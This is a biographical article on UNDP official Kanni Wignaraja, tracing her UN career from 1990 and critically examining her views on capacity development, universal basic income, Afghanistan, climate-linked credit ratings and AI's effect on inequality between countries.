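# Kanni Wignaraja: United Nations career and views on AI and inequality between countries

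## Education and United Nations career, 1990 to 2019

Kanni Wignaraja is a Sri Lankan development economist who has worked for the United Nations since 1990. Since December 2019 she has directed the Asia and Pacific bureau of the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), the UN's main development agency. She holds the rank of Assistant Secretary-General, one step below Under-Secretary-General. Her views on AI attract attention because of that post. In late 2025 her bureau warned that AI may widen inequality between countries, and she became one of the people who spoke publicly about the warning. Her background is in public administration rather than computing. She spent much of her earlier career working on how poorer countries can build effective public institutions and how the UN's many agencies can work together in those countries.

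### How the UN works in a country

Several UN agencies, funds and programmes usually work in the same developing country, each with its own budget, mandate and headquarters. For example, the World Health Organization advises on health and the Food and Agriculture Organization on farming. These bodies together make up the UN development system, and the heads of their local offices form a "country team". UNDP has an unusually wide mandate. UNDP (2026) describes its purpose as ending "the injustice of poverty, inequality and climate change" and says it has experts and partners in 170 countries. Much of its work is advising governments, running projects with them and strengthening their institutions.

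Wignaraja has held both of the senior UN development jobs at country level. A Resident Representative heads UNDP's office and, according to UNDP's *Our Team* page for Zambia, is "ultimately accountable" for its programme and operations. A Resident Coordinator leads the whole UN country team and tries to unite the agencies behind one plan agreed with the government. Until 2019 one person usually did both jobs, so the official who was supposed to mediate between the agencies also ran one of them. UNDP also paid most of the cost of the coordinator system. In a report to the General Assembly, UN Secretary-General António Guterres put the basic cost of the coordinators and their offices in 129 countries at $175 million a year (United Nations, 2017).

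### Education and first posts

Wignaraja studied economics at Bryn Mawr College and then earned a master's degree in public administration at Princeton, where her field was development economics. Her official biographies don't include the year of either degree. Before joining the UN, she consulted for the Ford Foundation in New York and the International Centre for Ethnic Studies in Colombo, according to her UN System Staff College biography, *Kanni Wignaraja*.

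Wignaraja joined the UN in 1990 as policy and evaluation officer of UN Volunteers, which recruits volunteers for UN work. The date comes from *Ms. Kanni Wignaraja of Sri Lanka* (2019), the UN's announcement of her current appointment. UNSSC says the job was in Geneva.

The published record has the least detail on the 1990s. In the Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation interview *Leadership not by title*, Wignaraja recalled being sent early in her career to lead a difficult country mission. The UN's representative there telephoned to complain about her age, but her director refused to replace her. She also described working in Southern and Eastern Africa on the UN's early response to AIDS, when many colleagues wanted to leave the epidemic to others. Her team leader told her that people without a sense of justice should not work for the UN. Wignaraja gave no dates for these events. The African work matches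 none of the posts in her official biographies, so it may have been a temporary assignment.

Wignaraja next held three jobs concerned with Asia, judging by the order in which UNSSC lists them. She was UNDP's interim deputy representative in Indonesia, then chief of regional programmes in the Asia-Pacific bureau, which she now directs, and then Deputy Resident Representative in Vietnam. Only the Vietnam post has a published date. UNDP (2025) places it "in early 2000", which could mean the first months of that year or the first years of the decade.

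### Capacity development

Sometime after Vietnam, Wignaraja moved to the Bureau for Development Policy, the part of UNDP's New York headquarters that developed policies and methods for its country offices. She was a senior policy adviser there and became director of its Capacity Development Group. A later staff college profile, UNSSC's *Kanni Wignaraja, Yannick Glemarec*, adds that she co-chaired a working group on capacity development for the whole UN development system. Her official biographies do not give the date she became director, but she still held the post in December 2009, when she signed the opening essay of the group's biennial report. She left for Zambia in 2010.

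"Capacity development" is UN jargon that people in the field used for anything from a training workshop to the founding of a ministry. In 2009 the group published a short primer to clarify the term, *Capacity Development* by Andie Davis and Tsegaye Lemma. It defines capacity development as the process by which people, organisations and societies gain, strengthen and keep the ability to "set and achieve their own development objectives".

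They present capacity development as the latest of four approaches to aid. Rich countries began by lending or granting money, but projects stopped when the money ran out. Then they sent foreign experts to run projects, often with little connection to local priorities. The third approach, "technical cooperation", involved more training and more attention to national policies, but it was expensive and donors still drove it. Capacity development is supposed to start from the skills and institutions a country already has, and to leave the country in charge.

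Davis and Lemma propose a fairly strict test. A project counts only if it leads to change that its intended beneficiaries generate and sustain themselves. A foreign expert who fills a vacant job in a ministry fails the test, however useful the work, but one who coaches the ministry's staff for a limited period and then leaves can pass. A donor that buys supplies for a government also fails, but helping the government set up its own honest purchasing system would qualify.

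Capacity, on this account, exists at three levels: the skills of individuals, the structure and procedures of organisations, and the "enabling environment" of laws, policies, power relations and social norms. The levels depend on each other. Suppose that a health ministry buys medicines badly. Training its purchasing officers may achieve little unless the government also rewrites its purchasing rules and gives the officers a reason to follow them. Davis and Lemma locate most of the change in four areas, namely institutional arrangements, leadership, knowledge and accountability. They then lay out a cycle of work in five steps:

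1. Bring together the people who stand to benefit, and settle who will do what.
2. Compare existing capacity with the capacity that the goal requires.
3. Design a response that builds on existing strengths, with a budget and indicators of progress.
4. Carry it out through the country's own systems, with a plan for outsiders to leave.
5. Evaluate it by whether institutions perform better, not by how much money or training went in.

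These ideas are sensible but hard to test. If capacity means the ability to achieve one's own development goals, the primer's slogan that capacity "is development" is nearly true by definition. The success stories also provide little evidence. Davis and Lemma credit land reform and local farm markets for the fall in China's rural poverty from 76 percent in 1980 to 23 percent in 1985, but they do not separate the effect of institutional capacity from that of other changes in those years.

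The primer's most instructive case is a failure in Timor-Leste. When the country voted for independence in 1999, its state had no legal framework, no staff and hardly any offices. With heavy UN support, it passed laws and trained officials so quickly that people called it a success, and the UN began to withdraw. In 2006 violence broke out and the new institutions' chains of command collapsed. Noura Hamladji, a UNDP official who had worked there, concludes in the primer that quick wins can lead to an equally quick withdrawal of support, and that time is the scarcest resource in this work.

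Wignaraja directed and edited the primer. The acknowledgements credit Davis and Lemma with developing it under her direction, so some accounts overstate her role by calling her its lead author. She also helped write an earlier UDNP practice note on capacity development, from 2008. She and Lara Yocarini produced its final version after a long drafting process that involved many other people.

Wignaraja set out her own views most clearly in the essay that opens the group's biennial report, UNDP's *Does Capacity Matter?* (2009). She wrote it during the global financial crisis, with about five years left to meet the Millennium Development Goals, the UN's 2015 targets on poverty, health and education. She argued that support for institutions needs to grow during a crisis. She also treated building capacity as political, which the primer's five steps tend to obscure. In her view, it shifts power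 and forces trade-offs, so it needs leaders who will stay committed to it, and a one-off project is not enough. She wrote that the gains from development are "only as good as the national capacities upon which it rests". Her bureau later made a similar argument about AI, warning that countries without the necessary infrastructure, skills and institutions will miss its benefits.

She thought developing countries could learn much from each other. Her examples included Botswana's long investment in public management, Malaysia's quick upgrading of its civil service, and the freedom Bangladesh and the Philippines gave local groups to hold government to account.

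In its daily work, the group assessed how well the Palestinian Prime Minister's office could plan public services, and whether towns in the Western Balkans could provide clean water, waste collection and primary schooling. In Tanzania, it advised on an online system that let anyone see where aid money went. UNDP reports these as services delivered, which does not show whether the institutions later performed better, the standard set in the primer.

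### Zambia, 2010 to 2013

Wignaraja was both Resident Coordinator and Resident Representative in Zambia, from 2010 to 2013 according to UNSSC. The UN later abolished this double role. Zambia was a "self-starter" in Delivering as One, a scheme under which the UN agencies in a country work to a common plan, meaning that it adopted the scheme on its own initiative and not as an official pilot. United Nations consultations in 2017 found that coordinators in Delivering as One countries might spend close to 90 percent of their time on matters common to all the agencies, while those elsewhere might spend closer to half.

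Her public statements in Zambia were about who gains from growth. In May 2011, after a UN conference in Turkey set a goal of halving the number of "least developed countries" from 48 to 24 within a decade, The Globe's *Zambia No More in an LDC Trap, Says UN Resident Coordinator* (2011) reported her assessment of the country's prospects. Zambia's economy had grown by an average of more than 5 percent a year for ten years. She said this had helped with infrastructure and primary school enrolment, but the benefits now had to reach the poor in villages and towns.

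She wanted the new jobs to come from a wider range of crops, food processing and environmentally friendly business, and she thought eco-tourism could become a major industry. On exports, she said bluntly that easier access to foreign markets would not be enough. Zambian producers would also have to modernise, move into higher-value goods, meet international quality standards and market themselves better than their competitors. These were conventional views on development at the time, but she was already distinguishing between a country's average growth and who benefits from it.

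### DOCO and the reform of 2018

After coordinating United Nations agencies in one country, Wignaraja became director of the Development Operations Coordination Office (DOCO) in New York, where she supported the people who did that work in every country. She started in December 2013 according to UNSSC, but the United Nations announcement of 2019 lists her term as 2014 to 2018.

DOCO was the secretariat of the UN Development Group, in which the heads of the UN's development agencies agreed on common policies, and it helped write the group's guidance for country teams. Its staff also advised Resident Coordinators on joint plans, shared communications and shared office services, and supported the assessment, selection and training of new coordinators.

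For most of Wignaraja's time at DOCO, the office seems to have supported the UN's resident coordinators without managing them. The Secretary-General's report of 2017 assigns their management and oversight to UNDP's regional directors, as chairs of the UN Development Group's regional teams, and proposes to transfer those powers to DOCO. Her authority over the coordinators is therefore less clear than her biographies suggest. *Kanni Wignaraja*, UNDP's current profile, describes her as "overseeing a network of 130+ UN Resident Coordinators".

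The same report recommended splitting the double role Wignaraja had held in Zambia. Guterres gave two main reasons. The first was that people the UN consulted doubted that a coordinator who also ran UNDP's office could be impartial between UNDP and the other agencies. The second was that coordination had become too large a task to do part-time, especially once governments had adopted the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030, which cut across the agencies' mandates. Guterres said he had also heard in the consultations that UNDP's expertise and close relations with governments were valuable, so he proposed keeping the coordinators in shared premises with UNDP and having them buy administrative services from it. He estimated that the new system would cost $255 million a year, $80 million more than the old one.

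On 31 May 2018 the General Assembly adopted the plan without a vote, in the resolution *Repositioning of the United Nations development system* (2018). The resolution separated the two jobs and made the Resident Coordinator the UN's highest-ranking development official in a country. Heads of agencies would still answer to their own headquarters, but would also report periodically to the coordinator on their share of the common work. DOCO became a stand-alone office within the UN Secretariat, under an Assistant Secretary-General, and took over managing the coordinators.

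The money was less secure. Most of it had to come from outside the UN's regular budget: from a 1 percent levy on tightly earmarked donations, from a doubling of what the agencies already paid in, and from voluntary contributions by governments. Miroslav Lajčák, the Assembly's president, conceded that not everyone thought the resolution "the perfect document", as IISD's *UNGA Adopts Resolution on UN Development System Reform* (2018) reported. (IISD, the International Institute for Sustainable Development, is a research institute that follows UN negotiations.)

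The new arrangements took effect on 1 January 2019. UNDP (2019) announced that Lionel Laurens had presented his credentials to Zambia's foreign minister that October as UNDP Resident Representative, a post now separate from the coordinator's.

Wignaraja ran the office at the centre of this reform while the UN prepared it, and she may well have contributed. However, her official biographies do not credit her with a part in it, and the resolution does not mention her. In June 2018, Guterres chose Robert Piper, then head of UNDP's external relations bureau, to lead the transition under Deputy Secretary-General Amina Mohammed, according to IISD's *Secretary-General Announces Head of Transition Team for UN Development System* (2018).

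### Back to UNDP in 2019

Wignaraja returned to UNDP as DOCO was separating from it. Throughout 2019 she was special adviser to Achim Steiner, who headed the agency as Administrator, and acting director of its Bureau for Management Services. The bureau handles staffing, budget, purchasing, technology, legal affairs and security for operations that UNDP values at more than $5 billion a year.

On 18 November 2019 Guterres named her to lead the Asia and Pacific bureau, and she started on 1 December. A year earlier the job had included supervising the region's Resident Coordinators, but the reform had since removed that duty.

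## Regional director for Asia and the Pacific since 2019

Wignaraja took over UNDP's Asia-Pacific bureau in December 2019. It covers a region with three-fifths of the world's people, from Afghanistan to the small island states of the Pacific. Her predecessor, Haoliang Xu of China, had moved to UNDP's policy and programme bureau, according to the United Nations announcement of her appointment.

The bureau has its own economists, two of whom have been her co-authors, and she presents its findings to governments, donors and the press. The job also involves much travel and diplomacy. UNDP (2024) described a six-day visit to India in October 2024, when she met senior officials for economic affairs, agriculture and social justice. She also announced a platform to help Indian states finance development and launched a project on childcare for poorer families in cities, meant to help more women take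 paid work. But she has no power over governments' policies, and most of her proposals since 2019 would need action by finance ministries, donors or private companies.

Wignaraja set out broad aims on taking office, in a statement published by UNDP (2019). She described the region as an economic powerhouse held back by "deep-rooted inequalities", pockets of conflict and rapid climate change. She wanted to attract more public and private money to the Sustainable Development Goals, and called on young people to come up with new solutions.

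### Universal basic income

In April 2020, Wignaraja and Balazs Horvath, the bureau's chief economist, urged governments to include a universal basic income in their emergency pandemic spending. A universal basic income is a regular payment from the state to every citizen, whatever they earn and whether or not they work. The World Economic Forum published their article, *Universal basic income is the answer to the inequalities exposed by COVID-19* (Wignaraja and Horvath, 2020).

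Their main reason was that most workers in the region had nothing to fall back on. An estimated 1.3 billion people, two-thirds of the workforce, had informal jobs. In a UN News interview the following month, *Senior UN official calls for universal basic income to tackle growing inequality*, Wignaraja said that about 60 percent of people in the region had no social protection. When Bangladesh still had very few cases of the virus, more than a million garment workers there lost their jobs because factories could not get buttons and zippers from China. They had at most a week's wages to live on.

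Wignaraja and Horvath acknowledged that critics would say no country can afford to pay every citizen regularly and that the deficits would be impossible to finance. They called this "a valid concern" but argued that doing too little would cost governments more, since people who lose their livelihoods may turn to unrest, mass migration or extremist groups. They also argued that governments could find the money by ending fossil-fuel subsidies and cooperating to stop people and companies from evading tax. Governments would need to cooperate because a country that raised taxes alone would see capital leave for countries that had not.

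Wignaraja told UN News that tax havens, tax breaks, subsidies and illicit financial flows drain public money, and that fixing "any part" of the problem would pay for a basic income. She put developing countries' losses from illicit flows at more than a trillion dollars a year. This does not amount to a budget. A trillion dollars shared among the more than six billion people in those countries comes to about $160 each a year, or less than 50 cents a day. Governments could not collect close to the whole sum, because much of it is private money that they could tax but not keep. Her point about taxes is stronger, because most countries in the region collect little tax relative to the size of their economies and rely on indirect taxes that fall mainly on the poor. Changing that would be worthwhile even without a basic income.

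It is also unclear how universal or lasting the payment would be. Wignaraja and Horvath cited both Alaska's yearly payment to every resident and Canada's emergency payments, which the government at first promised for four months and only to workers who had lost income. They wanted to make the idea work in the long term, but a month later Wignaraja said it was "not forever". They also saw good arguments for attaching conditions, such as vaccinating children and sending them to school, though many supporters of a basic income would reject this. They wanted to keep the payment to a modest minimum to preserve the incentive to work.

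Calls for a basic income were common that spring, and Fortune (2020) quoted Wignaraja in an article about calls "from Brazil to Britain". By July UNDP was proposing a temporary basic income. The World Economic Forum (2020) reported UNDP's suggestion that countries could fund it with money they would otherwise have spent on servicing their debts. But the Group of 20 large economies had suspended debt payments only for the poorest countries, and only until the end of the year.

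### *The Great Upheaval*

Wignaraja's most substantial publication as regional director is *The Great Upheaval*, a book of 13 policy essays on how the region should recover from the pandemic. She edited it with Swarnim Waglé, the bureau's chief economic adviser, and UNDP released it in March 2022. The essays do not necessarily reflect UNDP's views. In their introduction, Waglé and Wignaraja (2022) write that the essays share the conclusion that countries this dependent on each other need more regional and international cooperation. They also want growth to reach more people, withstand shocks and do less damage to the environment.

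Waglé and Wignaraja are optimistic, perhaps too optimistic, about Asia's economic rise. They write that at the growth rates of recent decades, living standards in Asia would rise a hundredfold within one lifetime. That would take growth of almost 7 percent per person a year for seventy years, and few countries have sustained that for even half as long. They also conclude that the region's success brings more responsibility for climate action. Its larger economies now emit a great deal of carbon, so they can't leave all the work to the countries that industrialised first.

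Several of the essays take up questions from Wignaraja's earlier work on public institutions. Sanjay Reddy distinguishes a state's "capacity", the resources and expertise it has, from its "capability", its ability to use them when needed. For example, some of the countries with the best capacity in a 2019 ranking of readiness for health emergencies went on to handle the pandemic badly. Conversely, Sakiko Fukuda-Parr argues that most countries in the region coped fairly well with much less money and technology than Europe or North America, and she credits the strength of their governmental and social institutions. Both essays support Wignaraja's long-standing view that institutions matter, but Reddy also warns that an assessment made in advance may not predict how institutions will perform.

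Waglé and Wignaraja had better evidence on social protection than was available in April 2020. They cite World Bank figures showing that governments and others spent at least $800 billion on some 1,400 social protection measures in the first nine months of that year. But the cash transfer programmes lasted an average of 3.3 months, and low-income countries spent an average of only $6 per person. They take this as support for permanent safety nets over schemes improvised in a crisis. This seems more defensible than the basic income proposal, since a permanent system need not pay everyone.

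Unequal starting points are another theme. In their essay, John Roemer and Avidit Acharya distinguish inequality caused by people's choices, such as how hard they work, from inequality caused by circumstances they did not choose, such as their sex, ethnicity or parents' wealth. They want policy to cancel out the second kind. Paul Garnett applies a related idea to the internet, arguing that governments should set targets based on where technology is heading, because if they aim only for basic connections, people with better ones will keep pulling ahead. In his foreword, Achim Steiner, then the head of UNDP, put the cost of universal broadband by 2030 at $428 billion, at a time when 2.9 billion people were offline.

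In *The Great Upheaval*, a favourable review for the Kathmandu Post, Devkota (2024) found the book's advice on debt, broadband and regional cooperation particularly relevant to Nepal. The book is weakest on politics. In her essay, Inge Kaul asks states to replace power politics with cooperation that respects every country's sovereignty, and Waglé and Wignaraja themselves ask whether this is "idealism trumping reality". Kaul's answer, as they summarise it, relies on a widespread wish "to do better" after the pandemic. Donors' later cuts to aid for Afghanistan suggest that this wish did not last, at least among some of the governments that would have to pay.

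Wignaraja still argues for regional cooperation. Her UNDP author page lists two blog posts on the subject, one of which describes the "regional" as a public good. One example of what she might mean is the Chiang Mai initiative, which Khalil Hamdani recalls in his essay in the book. Asian countries agreed to swap currencies so that a country short of foreign money could draw on the others' reserves.

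### Afghanistan

Afghanistan was a harder case because most donors did not want to work with its government. Before the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, foreign aid paid for 75 percent of public spending and was worth nearly 40 percent of national income, according to a UNDP study summarised by the UN's news service in *Ten years of Afghan economic growth, reversed in just 12 months* (Global Issues, 2022). Donors then suspended most of the aid. At a press conference in October 2022, Wignaraja said that a $20 billion economy had lost about $5 billion in a year, TOLOnews reported. By UNDP's count, nearly 700,000 jobs had been lost by the middle of 2022, and the price of a basic basket of food had risen by 35 percent.

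Wignaraja argued that emergency relief could save lives but could not replace a working economy. She made this case to donors, briefing Danish members of parliament in May 2022 and following up with a UNDP economic outlook. In an interview with CNBC, she called for investment and said UNDP wanted to get small local businesses running again because "Afghans will feed Afghans", TOLOnews reported. UNDP had already supported 34,000 small businesses owned by women and hoped to reach 50,000 by the end of the year. It estimated that barring women from work could cost Afghanistan up to $1 billion, or 5 percent of its income.

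Donors had a serious reason to hesitate after the Taliban banned girls from secondary school in early 2022. Roxanna Shapour and Kate Clark of the Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research group, wrote that the ban could complicate any aid beyond humanitarian relief. Money that revives an economy also helps whoever governs it. According to TOLOnews, the Taliban's deputy economy minister, Abdul Latif Nazari, also wanted to move aid from relief to development, and his support is unlikely to have reassured donors.

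Supporting women's businesses directly is a partial answer, since the money does not have to pass through a ministry. But businesses need banks, and the Afghan banking system was badly damaged and would be difficult to repair without some agreement with the Taliban.

In a January 2024 interview about Afghanistan, Wignaraja said that about 85 percent of Afghans lived on less than a dollar a day (UNDP, *Supporting the Afghan people in their pursuit of peace and prosperity*, 2024). After another visit that March, she told reporters that 69 percent were "subsistence insecure" (Global Issues, *Afghanistan’s economy has ‘basically collapsed’*, 2024).

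By October 2025 the United States and other major donors were cutting even the relief money, and the International Crisis Group (2025), which studies conflicts, found that Afghanistan was sinking deeper into poverty. It urged donors to speed up talks with the Taliban about economic recovery. This supports Wignaraja's warning that relief was not enough, but nobody has really tested whether the investment she wanted would have worked under Taliban rule.

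### Credit ratings and climate

In December 2023, Wignaraja wrote *Credit ratings and climate chaos* with Emily Wilkinson, who studies island states at ODI, a think tank in London. They argued that small island states were suffering lower credit ratings because of a climate crisis they had not caused (Wilkinson and Wignaraja, 2023). A credit rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay. When an agency lowers a country's rating, lenders usually demand higher interest, which leaves the government with less to spend on sea walls, drainage and other protection against storms.

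During the pandemic, 11 of the 16 small island states with a credit rating received a downgrade or a negative outlook from at least one of the three big agencies, Moody's, Fitch and Standard & Poor's. Wilkinson and Wignaraja called the effect on development and climate protection "catastrophic". They accused the agencies of ideological bias and secrecy, and proposed regional or multilateral agencies as alternatives. They also wanted the existing agencies to explain how climate risks and efforts to adapt to them affect a country's rating.

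The figure of 11 out of 16 does not show that the agencies were biased. Many island economies depend on tourists, who had stopped coming, so a fair agency might have downgraded them too. In *Why climate change vulnerability is bad for sovereign credit ratings*, Cevik and Jalles also describe research by International Monetary Fund staff, which found that a country's vulnerability to climate change can affect its creditworthiness, borrowing costs and likelihood of default. If this risk is real, a more generous rating from a new agency would not help much, because lenders could ignore it.

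The same research found that resilience to climate change also matters, which supports the more modest of Wilkinson and Wignaraja's proposals. If a sea wall makes default less likely, a good rating method should take it into account, and a government should be able to see how much the wall will count towards its rating before building it.

Others have since taken up both ideas. *Climate-vulnerable nations need credit rating reform* (2024), from the International Institute for Environment and Development, a research organisation, suggested an agency that would specialise in such countries. In February 2026 Fitch published an analysis of how climate change may affect governments' credit. It found that small countries prone to extreme weather and exporters of fossil fuels may face the highest risks, according to *Climate risk threatens credit ratings for dozens of countries* (2026), a Bloomberg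 report in The Star. The openness that Wilkinson and Wignaraja asked for may therefore make borrowing more expensive for islands.

### Myanmar and the link between development and security

In April 2024 Wignaraja drew attention to the shrinking middle class in Myanmar, where the army had seized power three years earlier. UNDP usually works with governments, which is difficult in Myanmar and Afghanistan because many donors refuse to deal with the governments there. Wignaraja argued in the title of a blog post that countries in "constitutional limbo" need more development support, not less.

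On 19 June 2025, she made a related argument to the UN Security Council in an open debate on keeping international peace, presenting development as a source of security. UNDP also lists a blog post by her called "The Security Dividend of Development". The idea goes back at least to her article with Horvath, in which they warned that people without a safety net may be drawn into conflict or extremism.

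Afghanistan is an awkward example for this argument. It received enormous amounts of aid for twenty years, and its government still fell within weeks as foreign troops left. Wignaraja could reply that aid on that scale had not produced a sound economy. In its own study, UNDP blamed a lack of industry and heavy dependence on aid and imports for holding the country back. That reply is reasonable, but it narrows the claim a lot. Development spending does not bring security by itself, and a donor would want to know in advance which kinds do.

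### Indonesia, Sri Lanka and youth in 2026

Wignaraja's recent public statements have been more about growth. On a visit to Indonesia in June 2026, she said the country's experience had lessons for others about partnership, innovation and long-term investment, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia can offer experience in growth, environment* (2026). She has long favored developing countries learning from each other and not only from rich ones.

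She then spent two days in Sri Lanka, her country of birth, which was recovering from a severe economic crisis. She met government leaders and businesspeople, and UNDP shared a policy brief on how countries can withstand several shocks at once. In the Daily FT interview *Beyond stabilisation* (2026), she said that the country could never neglect economic stability but now also needed to grow. She said that other countries in Asia and the Pacific had shown the importance of sustained growth of around 5 to 7 percent a year, and that growth "has to be inclusive". She stressed the health of small and medium-sized firms, which produce nearly half of Sri Lanka's output.

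The range she gave is wide, since an economy growing at 5 percent a year doubles in about 14 years and one growing at 7 percent in about 10. The range is also close to what the government already wanted. In June the deputy finance minister had confirmed a target of 5 percent for 2026 and 7 percent in the medium term, according to Daily FT's *Govt. maintains 5% growth target, eyes path to 7% medium-term expansion* (2026). He too called for inclusive growth, though there were concerns about rising interest rates and the pace of public investment. A few weeks later President Anura Kumara Dissanayake aimed for 7 to 8 percent, to come largely from exports of electronics and information technology, according to Daily FT's *President eyes 7-8% growth with push into IT, electronics exports* (2026).

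Making such growth inclusive is harder, and the growth rate alone is a poor guide to who benefits. When Wignaraja worked in Zambia, the economy had grown at a similar rate for years, yet she was still saying that the benefits had to reach the poor. Support for small firms may help, but their share of output does not show how much they pay their workers or whether poor people can get the jobs.

Wignaraja was still regional director in September 2026. On the 16th, around the opening of the UN General Assembly, she took part in a discussion of the problems facing young people in Asia and the Pacific. The other participants included ambassadors from the region and Alexander De Croo, who now heads UNDP, according to Prokerala's *UNDP youth champions and advocates share India's perspective during UN General Assembly* (2026). Sanjana Sanghi, UNDP's youth champion in India, argued that governments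 should treat young people as partners in decision-making, not just as beneficiaries. Six years earlier, Wignaraja had told UN News that the young people looking for work were growing in number and better educated each year, and that the job market was not growing fast enough to take them.

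## What Wignaraja has said about AI

Wignaraja's main statements on AI, all from 2025 and 2026, are three posts on UNDP's website, one of them written with a colleague, and her remarks at the launch of her bureau's report on AI and inequality between countries. As a development official, she is mostly concerned with what governments can do with AI and who gains or loses from it.

### "Generative Human Development", May 2025

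Wignaraja's first post appeared on 16 May 2025, the month UNDP launched its global Human Development Report about AI, *A Matter of Choice*. In UNDP's *Generative Human Development* (2025), she adopted that report's position that AI should add to people's abilities instead of imitating or replacing them. She thought the debate in Asia had become polarised between people who expected AI to speed up progress enormously and people who saw it as an "existential threat". She wrote that both groups had a point but might miss the chance to guide the technology. She wanted to treat AI as "a new sphere for broadening human choices and agency".

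She described four ways AI might help. It could widen people's choices by improving public services. In Malaysia, UNDP was starting to use it in social protection so that help would reach the right people sooner and the government could adjust it quickly in an emergency. AI could also reduce risk, as in India, where analysis of mapping data helped estimate crop yields and anticipate pests. She thought it could adapt to local conditions, and cited an application for village planning that 100 Indonesian villages had tried. Finally, she hoped it would build trust in government. Nepal had a new chatbot that explained public services and collected people's feedback, and Sri Lanka was bringing AI into its public services while it worked on rules and ethics.

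There is little evidence for these benefits. Wignaraja described what the Malaysian project was intended to do. For Indonesia, she gave the number of villages but no measure of whether they planned better. None of her examples yet shows institutions performing better, which was the test her capacity development group set in 2009, though some were probably too new to show this.

She did mention possible harms, including mass job losses, wider income and gender gaps, and pressure on the environment from AI's energy use. Nearly all appear in a single sentence about what other people fear. She wrote nothing about some countries falling behind others. She also gave the three dimensions of human development as "health, education, and life expectancy", which counts health twice. The third dimension in UNDP's Human Development Index is income, and income gaps between countries would be central to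 her next post.

### "Racing Ahead or Left Behind", November 2025

UNDP's *Racing Ahead or Left Behind* (2025), published on 22 November, announced a report by Wignaraja's bureau, *The Next Great Divergence: Why AI may widen inequality between countries*. Wignaraja wrote in the post that some countries were sprinting ahead, while others lacked the digital infrastructure, skills or rules to start but were feeling the disruption anyway.

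She asked governments to consider AI through a "triple lens" of people, economy and governance. AI can include people or shut them out, create new businesses or destroy jobs, and make public institutions faster, provided that access is wide and safeguards are strong. She expected countries to diverge because of how these areas affect each other. For example, a country whose workers lack digital skills may attract little investment in AI, and a government with few specialists may then struggle to regulate the systems it imports.

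Countries in the region start from very different positions, with average incomes that differ by a factor of 200, so Wignaraja wanted each to have a roadmap that fits its circumstances and ambitions. This advice resembles her earlier work on capacity development, which also started from what a country already had.

Wignaraja also used the post to ask UNDP's own staff to improve their skills and systems, to listen to countries and let them chart their own course, and to put AI at the core of UNDP's policy and programme work, "not as an afterthought". This last request is consistent with her warning about AI if a large part of the danger is that poor countries will adopt the technology too slowly. It is harder to reconcile with the tailored roadmaps, because a good programme in a district without reliable electricity might use hardly any AI, and staff could find that difficult to say when their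 headquarters wants AI at the core of their work.

Her definition of the Next Great Divergence is the most questionable part of the post. The name refers to the Great Divergence of the 19th century, when incomes and lifespans in the industrialising countries pulled away from those elsewhere. Wignaraja used the new name for a period in which AI increases inequality between countries. She wrote that this was "already upon us", unless governments took "decisive corrective action now". This is inconsistent, because action can only shorten or reverse a divergence that has already begun.

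UNDP is more careful elsewhere. Its web page on the report *The Next Great Divergence* describes "a potential period of rising inequality" and lists among its key messages that divergence "is not inevitable". In a January 2026 article, also titled *The Next Great Divergence* and first published by the Brookings Institution, the bureau wrote that the forces widening the gap "may dominate" if nobody intervenes.

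Wignaraja may have meant that the conditions for divergence are already in place. That is easier to defend, since countries clearly differ in their access to AI and their ability to use it. Unequal access could increase inequality between countries, but she gave no figures showing that it had begun to do so, so the "may" in the report's title is safer.

Wignaraja also feared that AI could reverse what she called the Great Convergence, the era in which technologies such as electricity lifted hundreds of millions of people out of poverty. But electricity probably widened the gap between countries before it helped to narrow it, because rich countries had it decades before most poor ones did. If AI follows the same course, poorer countries might fall behind for a time and then catch up.

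### The Bangkok launch, December 2025

At the launch in Bangkok on 2 December, Wignaraja said that with AI "we can't rely on the same triggers or the same pace of catch-up", and that a country's starting point "matters more than ever". UNDP's account of the event, *Experts call for people-first AI strategies* (2025), quotes these remarks but does not include her explanation of what the old triggers were. UNDP's press release from that day, *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025), credits technology, trade and development with the past half-century of catching up.

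One way to fill in her argument is with the example of a poor country that used to grow by making goods cheaply for export, using machines already perfected elsewhere. AI may take over some of the work that such countries used to win because their labour was cheap. AI also does little for people without electricity, an internet connection and some training. One objection is that a chatbot can reach anyone with a phone much faster than a factory can, and UNDP reports that nearly 70 percent of AI users already live in developing countries.

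Another speaker's account also complicates her claim about starting points. Sak Segkhoonthod, a senior expert at Thailand's electronic transactions agency, said its little-noticed AI governance "clinic" became a national centre almost overnight after ChatGPT's release. Institutions can evidently grow quickly when a government wants them to, but Thailand already had the agency and the specialists, and many poorer countries have neither.

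Wignaraja also told the audience that, for UNDP, the central question about AI is how it affects the most vulnerable person, who in most of the region's countries is a young woman: "If you protect her, you protect the entire population." UNDP's findings give some support for this focus, since they suggest that AI threatens women's jobs more than men's and has already reduced openings for people in their early twenties. Urvashi Aneja, founder of the Digital Futures Lab in India, said on the panel that many of the entry-level jobs in which people learn a profession are disappearing, so governments need to rethink training and apprenticeships.

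This is a useful rule for designing policy, because a training scheme that works for a young woman with no smartphone and little free time will probably work for most other people too. But taken literally it is too strong, since protecting her does not specifically help a 50-year-old clerk whose job AI can do. It also concerns inequality within a country, while the report's title refers to inequality between countries. A country could catch up with richer ones while its young women fell further behind its men. Wignaraja had drawn a similar distinction in Zambia.

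Wignaraja said that day that without action "we will see inequalities widen fast". Her chief economist, Philip Schellekens, who presented the report, was less certain. He said that nobody could predict with certainty how AI would develop or affect development, and that the aim was to map out plausible pathways "somewhere between the hysteria and the hype".

### Statements in 2026

UNDP presented the report to diplomats in New York on 21 January 2026, at a policy dialogue titled "Asia-Pacific: The Next Great Divergence?" Nepal's ambassador to the UN, Lok Bahadur Thapa, co-chaired the dialogue and called for a human-centred approach to AI, narrower digital divides and stronger capacity and governance, according to Diplomat Nepal's *Ambassador Thapa Co-Chairs UNDP High-Level Dialogue on AI and Asia-Pacific Development*. The article does not mention Wignaraja, so it is unclear whether she spoke.

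UNDP published *The Pacific's Stake in Shaping AI's Future* on 17 July 2026, a week after governments met in Geneva for the first session of a UN dialogue on how to govern AI. Wignaraja wrote it with Munkhtuya Altangerel, the head of UNDP's Pacific office in Fiji. They accepted that small island countries have catching up to do, and praised Tonga for bringing in commercial 5G and rebuilding its public services around digital technology. But they argued that treating AI only as a matter of catching up overlooks what the Pacific could teach others.

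Wignaraja and Altangerel's main example is unwritten knowledge. Pacific communities pass down much of what they know about navigation, weather, land and the ocean by word of mouth and practice. They hold this knowledge in common, and some of it is sacred and deliberately unwritten. Wignaraja and Altangerel pointed out that AI developers did not design today's models with such knowledge in mind, and that debates about governing AI largely ignore it.

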